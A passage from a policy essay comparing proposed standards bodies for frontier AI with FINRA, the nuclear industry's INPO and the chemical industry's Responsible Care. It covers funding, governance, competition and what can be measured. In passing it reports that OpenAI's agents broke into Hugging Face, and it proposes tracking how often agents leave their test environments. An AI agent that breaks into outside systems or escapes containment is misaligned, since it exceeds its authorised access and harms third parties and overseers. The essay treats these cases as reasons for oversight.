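Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei broadly agreed on outside testing before release, and on a body that could certify compliance and restrict access to dangerous models. The companies also had a practical reason to want fixed rules. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, OpenAI had just made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request, and Anthropic had disabled two models because of export controls. Both companies considered the demands excessive. A standards body might ask for more testing overall, but the companies would know in advance what it required.

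According to the same story, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal inside the Trump administration for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC.

### From a public regulator to a private one

The administration's plan stalled. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. The three companies had been discussing their own body before Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after the essay.

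By late September the companies had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the plan as going ahead "without government oversight". *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The body had apparently not opened by early December.

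According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the new body would support outside testing, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The last task could be valuable because each company now decides for itself what its promises mean. The working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself or leave that to others, including the Commerce Department's testing centre.

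| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The companies' plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Federal law | Federal oversight, in a form still to be decided | The companies' own agreement |
| Who must take part | Nearly all firms that trade securities with the public | Nobody at first, later every developer of a frontier-class model in the US market | Undecided |
| Who pays | Brokerage firms | Mostly the industry | Not announced |
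| Who governs | A board with more public than industry members | A board that includes outside experts and open-source representatives | Names under discussion |
| Penalty | Fines, suspension or expulsion | None at first, later exclusion from the US market | Not set out |
| Who can overrule it | The SEC and the courts | The federal government, presumably | No public agency |

Hassabis's proposal has private staff, industry funding and a public overseer, as FINRA does, but leaves compulsory membership for later. Making membership compulsory would probably need an act of Congress, and Trump opposed AI legislation. The companies' plan also drops the public overseer, so it looks more like Responsible Care after it introduced certification than like FINRA.

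A private body can still have some power through contracts. Its members could agree in advance to accept fines, or cloud providers could refuse to host a model that had not passed, though such joint refusals would raise the antitrust problem again. But a company that dislikes its result can leave. If three companies fund the body equally, it loses a third of its budget when one leaves, whereas losing one broker would barely affect FINRA's budget. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest tying several years of funding to guaranteed access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw its funding or its models.

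They also want the definition of "safe" to be written without any industry money. They cite as a warning the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Graham Steele reaches a similar conclusion about finance more generally in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* (2026), accepting a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but not as a substitute for public oversight.

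Smaller companies have a different worry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accusing the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" and asking who would write the rules. Hassabis's plan partly addresses this concern by including open-source seats on the board and exempting weaker models. The companies' plan invites more suspicion because three competitors would help decide which rivals need testing. They would have little control over Meta, though. 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

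### How far AI companies resemble nuclear operators

AI developers share a reputation to some extent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the advocacy groups that sued in November named five companies. A disaster caused by one developer's model would probably bring strict laws for all of them, so they have the same reason to pay for a common inspector that the nuclear utilities had in 1979.

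AI companies also compete for the same customers, which most utilities in 1979 did not. A utility usually had a local monopoly, so it lost nothing by showing another utility how it trained its operators. It could also ask its state regulator to let it recover safety costs through electricity prices. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn trade secrets worth billions, so peer inspection would have to rely on neutral evaluators such as METR. A small scandal at one AI company may simply send its customers to another.

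Nuclear power later became more competitive, which partly tests whether competition ruins a system like INPO's. From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power on open markets. The economist Catherine Hausman found in a 2014 study that safety improved after the sales. Competition evidently need not weaken safeguards when inspectors and a strong regulator are already in place. But a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its owner has a direct financial reason to prevent faults. An AI developer may lack that incentive, because a model that can help attackers may keep earning money.

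The two industries also differ in where the danger arises. Hassabis's proposed body would examine a model in the weeks before release, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. INPO's inspectors watched how people ran a plant day to day, which is closer to what an outsider would need to see in a company that tests dangerous agents. The AI equivalent would be an inspector who checks whether monitoring is switched on and how quickly staff respond to an alert.

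Foreign rivals weaken the penalties more in AI than in nuclear power or stockbroking. An American utility can't lose customers to a Chinese reactor, and a foreign broker generally has to register to serve Americans. Hassabis would apply his tests to frontier models from any country, but Americans could still download an open-weight model that had never passed them. In July, the arrival of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, also strengthened opposition to approval rules. David Sacks blamed its success on America "tying itself in knots".

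In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators from the Soviet Union, the United States and other countries founded a world association to share lessons and inspect each other's plants. They could cooperate despite the hostility between their governments because a safer civilian reactor gave neither side a military advantage. AI developers might be able to exchange methods for containing agents on the same basis, but they are unlikely to share details of how they train those agents.

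The lack of agreed measures may be the hardest problem for an AI inspector. INPO could count unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was failing only because a 1986 law made companies report their emissions, whether or not they had joined. Nguyen and colleagues point out that AI has no settled science of assessment, since benchmarks become too easy as models improve, and models change after they are tested. They recommend continuous monitoring, and certifying a developer's processes rather than a single test result.

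Auditing only procedures would repeat the weakness of certified Responsible Care, under which a company can follow good procedures and still pollute. A standards body could also require every developer to record the same few measures, such as how often an agent leaves its test environment and how long staff take to notice. If reporting were voluntary, the companies that reported most honestly would look the most dangerous. The chemical industry's figures were useful because federal law required them from companies both inside and outside the program.
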